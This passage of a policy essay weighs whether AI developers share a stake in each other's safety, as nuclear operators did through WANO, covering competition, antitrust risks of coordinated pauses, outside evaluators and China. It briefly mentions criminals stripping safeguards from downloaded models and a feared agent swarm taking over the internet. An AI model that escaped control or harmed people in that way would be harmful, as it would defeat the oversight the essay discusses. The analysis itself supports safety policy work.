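Rivals can gain at most the customers of the company that had the accident, while the cost of new rules can keep rising as accidents get worse. Developers may therefore have a shared stake in preventing severe accidents but not moderate ones. Customers may also stop buying agents from any company. A hospital that drops one company's agent after a death might go back to using its own staff.

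The law can create a shared stake even when the market does not. In the table's last case, each developer must pay £40 million towards the victims' compensation, which is more than any rival gains from the accident, so every rival loses money overall. The Price-Anderson Act would similarly require American reactor owners to contribute to compensation.

Most electricity utilities in 1989 could not gain customers from each other's accidents, so Marshall could help a plant manager in Leningrad without strengthening a competitor. AI developers sell similar products to the same people in much of the world. Anyone unhappy with one chatbot can open another within a minute, and a business that built its software around one company's model can often switch to a rival's with some extra work.

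They also compete for investors. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, but OpenAI said it would hold off for the year while it continued its safety efforts. Anthropic could benefit from going public first. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a critical response to Amodei's essay, points out that Anthropic was winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row, when Amodei called for a slower one. But OpenAI's number of users grew strongly over the year, so its rivals probably haven't gained many customers from its accidents.

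Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how competition improves safety through a "Race to the Top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. He has seen something similar with customers and the media. This may well make AI safer, but it works by rewarding a developer for being visibly more responsible than its rivals. The developer loses some of that advantage when the others catch up, whereas a nuclear utility lost nothing when a weak plant improved.

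Some developers may gain from new rules, which nuclear operators mostly dreaded. When Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, he also called on governments to require this of other frontier developers. Such a rule would cost Anthropic less than a company with no similar plans, because Anthropic has already started. After a rival's accident, a careful developer might therefore gain customers while a competitor has to spend heavily to catch up.

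It is doubtful, then, that accidents like the Medicare breach leave rivals worse off overall, but an accident that killed people easily could.

### Trade secrets and competition law

AI developers can probably learn more from each other's accidents than Western operators could learn about engineering from the RBMK. Amodei wrote that incidents similar to the one at Hugging Face, but less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. This is nearly the opposite of the nuclear engineers' "we don't build our reactors that way". Anthropic had already disclosed its own incidents, so Amodei's admission was less of a concession than it might seem, but a warning from one laboratory is still useful to the others if the same thing can go wrong at all of them.

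WANO-style visits would be much harder to arrange between AI developers. A team of engineers from OpenAI and Google that spent three weeks at Anthropic would see training methods and unreleased models that their employers would want to copy. WANO counts it as a benefit when reviewers take ideas home, but a reviewer from a rival AI developer who did so could be taking trade secrets.

Amodei instead proposes giving "ongoing, employee-like access" to outside evaluators such as METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report. They would have desks, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the developer kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. By November, evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and Sam Altman had promised that OpenAI would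 do the same.

This mostly solves the trade-secret problem. Evaluators who worked at several companies could also recognise a fault they had already seen elsewhere. But rivals' engineers would not learn from each other as WANO's reviewers do, and chief executives would feel less pressure from their peers.

Competition law is a serious obstacle to a joint slowdown but a smaller one to most of the kinds of cooperation WANO runs. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists several ways for developers to work together, including testing each other's models, sharing reports of near misses, lending computing power for safety work and agreeing to pause development. Their legal risks differ a good deal. American courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm to competition, but they generally condemn agreements to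 limit output without considering any justification. A pause is, in form, an agreement not to develop or sell products.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, works through a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

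- **Each company decides for itself.** Without an agreement there is little legal risk, but also little reason to expect the others to stop.
- **Each company signs a contract with the same auditor.** The auditor runs the tests and triggers the pauses. A court might accept this, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.
- **The companies sign an agreement with each other.** A court could condemn this automatically.

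To work, a pause would need duties to notify, verify and punish, but these would also help prove that the companies had an illegal agreement. Safety may not be an adequate defence. When an American engineers' association argued that competitive bidding endangered the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the competition statute. A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damages.

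AI developers who only warned and inspected each other would not be limiting anyone's output, just as WANO's members have never agreed to generate less electricity. They would still have to keep prices and business plans out of their discussions. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption from competition law before working on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Felstead is more sympathetic to the developers but also opposes a general exemption. He would prefer official guidance on what developers may do together. The American competition authorities have opened an inquiry into new guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

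### Acting before a disaster

Nuclear operators founded INPO after Three Mile Island and WANO after Chernobyl, and made WANO's reviews compulsory only after Fukushima. AI developers have at least started earlier. The four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of Amodei publishing his essay on Saturday 12 September 2026, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). At the end of the month, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

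The executives were not acting purely from foresight, however, because they were responding to small accidents. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind, the Hugging Face incident and the fact that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The executives' agreement also came soon after a researcher left Anthropic with a dire public warning. This is not a criticism of them, since people report near misses so that others can learn before anyone dies. The nuclear industry had failed to do this with its sticking relief valves.

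It is harder to tell what developers will give up. OpenAI has postponed its share offering, and both companies have agreed to let evaluators in. But a company gives up nothing by endorsing a slower pace until it holds back a model it could have sold. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make them binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

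In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. None did, and Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. In 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Amodei wrote in a November essay that stopping altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, and proposed legislation that would include audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had rejected a slowdown before the essay appeared. By 16 September, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) was reporting a wider disagreement.

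AI developers may also have less time. WANO's founders signed its charter three years after Chernobyl, and the association tried its first peer review three years after that. The world's reactors hardly changed in the meantime. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles roughly every four months, according to METR figures that Felstead cites. At that rate, it would double nine times in three years, so an association that took as long as WANO to start would begin work on very different systems from the ones that had worried its founders.

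Developers have therefore shown that they can agree quickly after a near miss, but not yet that they will accept large losses to prevent something worse.

### Chinese developers and other outsiders

WANO's Western founders set out to include the operator that worried them most. Amodei's plan instead begins with companies in democratic countries and turns to China and other authoritarian states only in its last step, although he says the steps need not happen strictly in order. The Decoder described one of his earlier essays as "Cold War logic in AI clothing" because it framed cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off. The Toda Peace Institute objects that a danger as large as the one Amodei describes would not be confined to one coalition. It wants a United Nations process on how to verify what developers are doing,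 drawing on the experience of arms control to design checks that work between hostile states.

Accusations of copying make cooperation with Chinese developers harder. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which is common and not in itself illegal. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks that July.

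The Cold War was in some ways a worse starting point, because the American and Soviet governments had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other. But that quarrel was between governments, and the utilities did not accuse the Soviet ministry of stealing from them. The quarrel over copying involves the AI companies themselves as well as their governments. A Chinese developer that learns how an American company makes its models reliable may also be able to sell a better and cheaper competitor.

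American and Chinese AI developers also need each other less than Soviet and Western nuclear operators did. The Soviet ministry had just been through the worst accident in the history of nuclear power and wanted Western experience for its next reactors. No Chinese developer has had a comparable disaster, and the leading ones are only months behind their American rivals.

It is also unclear whether American developers would suffer from an accident with a Chinese model. After Chernobyl, Italian voters had no power over Soviet reactors, so they closed Italy's own. The American government, however, could ban Chinese models, which would send their American customers to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Western nuclear operators had no such protection in 1986, which may be the biggest difference between the two cases.

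There is some basis for cooperation, though. In November Amodei welcomed steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The American and Soviet governments signed their agreement on reactor safety a year before the operators founded WANO, so contacts between officials might lead to contacts between engineers. According to ABC News, Amodei considers a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible agreement with China. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself harder still. Exchanging reports on accidents and near misses, roughly what WANO's members agreed to in 1989, would require less of either side than tests or limits on self-improvement, because neither would have to verify that the other had stopped doing anything.

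Some developers outside the Frontier Model Forum are American. One of them, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, joined the White House accord, so a president can sometimes assemble companies that an industry body has not. But a small developer with weak safeguards and few assets has little reason to join any such group. Cooperation would slow it down, and it would probably go bankrupt after a serious accident whether or not it had cooperated.

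### Three hard cases

The strength of the shared stake depends heavily on the kind of accident. The closest to the nuclear case would be one in which an AI agent in charge of a hospital pharmacy sends out the wrong doses and forty patients die. Journalists would immediately ask whether other companies' agents could do the same, and those companies might not be able to rule it out. Hospitals might stop using agents for this work, and then rivals would not gain the failed company's customers. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, told ABC News that "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures". That tolerance might not extend to a failure that killed forty people. Rivals would have a better defence if investigators traced the accident to a test that only this company had skipped, though many people were not persuaded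 after Chernobyl when Western engineers argued, with good reason, that their reactors differed from the RBMK.

Suppose that criminals download a model, remove its safeguards and use it to shut down a country's hospitals. No company runs the criminals' copy, and the developer cannot recall it. A nuclear plant, by contrast, has an operator who can repair it, and WANO can send a team back two years later to check. Other AI developers could have helped only before the release, for example by checking the safety tests. Afterwards their interests would diverge. A government might forbid the release of powerful models for download, which would hurt companies that publish their models and help those that keep them on their own servers. The best downloadable models are Chinese, so an American developer might well gain from such a ban. WANO's methods are poorly suited to this kind of accident because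 they depend on every dangerous machine having an operator.

The last case is a catastrophe so large that the industry's reputation no longer matters. Amodei worried in September that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that the danger would keep growing after that. A developer that expected to lose everything in such an event would have an enormous stake in its rivals' safety. If a company worth £100 billion faced the 1-in-1,000 yearly risk from the worked example, halving that risk would be worth £50 million a year to it alone, compared with £25,000 for each nuclear operator. Empty reassurance of the kind that Responsible Care may have offered would do nothing to protect the company.

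But everyone else would share that stake, and it has not made developers stop. In 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and his company went on building more powerful models. Felstead explains that this can happen because each laboratory may believe it is more careful than the others and conclude that it should stay in the race. Nuclear utilities had no reason to rush to build reactors before a less careful utility did. WANO's members have also been able to learn from each accident and carry on, which may not be possible after a catastrophe of this size.

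### The best case on each side

A defender of the comparison can concede the point about small accidents and argue only about severe ones, where AI developers may have a larger stake than nuclear operators ever had. If the Australian government planned rules for a whole industry after a breach with minor effects, it would presumably go much further after a disaster. Executives seem to know this. According to Open Magazine, Mark Zuckerberg stressed at the White House that the companies had to build public confidence in AI, as Marshall had said of nuclear power. AI systems also seem to go wrong in similar ways at different companies, so developers have technical as well as commercial reasons to help each other.

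The small number of frontier developers also helps, because a company that refuses to contribute is easy to notice. But with fewer companies, each has to pay more. In the original example, 199 operators split a shortfall of £1 million at about £5,000 each. Five AI companies would have to pay £200,000 each, which would be worthwhile only if an accident cost each company at least £400 million after subtracting the value of any customers the company gained. A loss that large is quite possible for companies of this size after a severe accident.

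Opponents of the comparison can reply that nuclear operators could help each other while giving up almost nothing, and that even so, this help did not get TEPCO to protect Fukushima Daiichi against a tsunami it had been warned about. AI developers have more reason to withhold help, because a warning or advice may strengthen a competitor. A developer with high standards might do better to lobby for a law that makes its rivals meet those standards than to help them privately. And the companies most likely to cause an accident may be the ones the others want to exclude.

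The opponents' argument is stronger for moderate accidents. For severe ones, much depends on whether customers would stop using AI or just change supplier, and the next serious incident should provide some evidence. If regulators then impose expensive changes on developers with clean records, and those developers don't gain the failed company's customers, their position will be much like that of the utilities in 1986.
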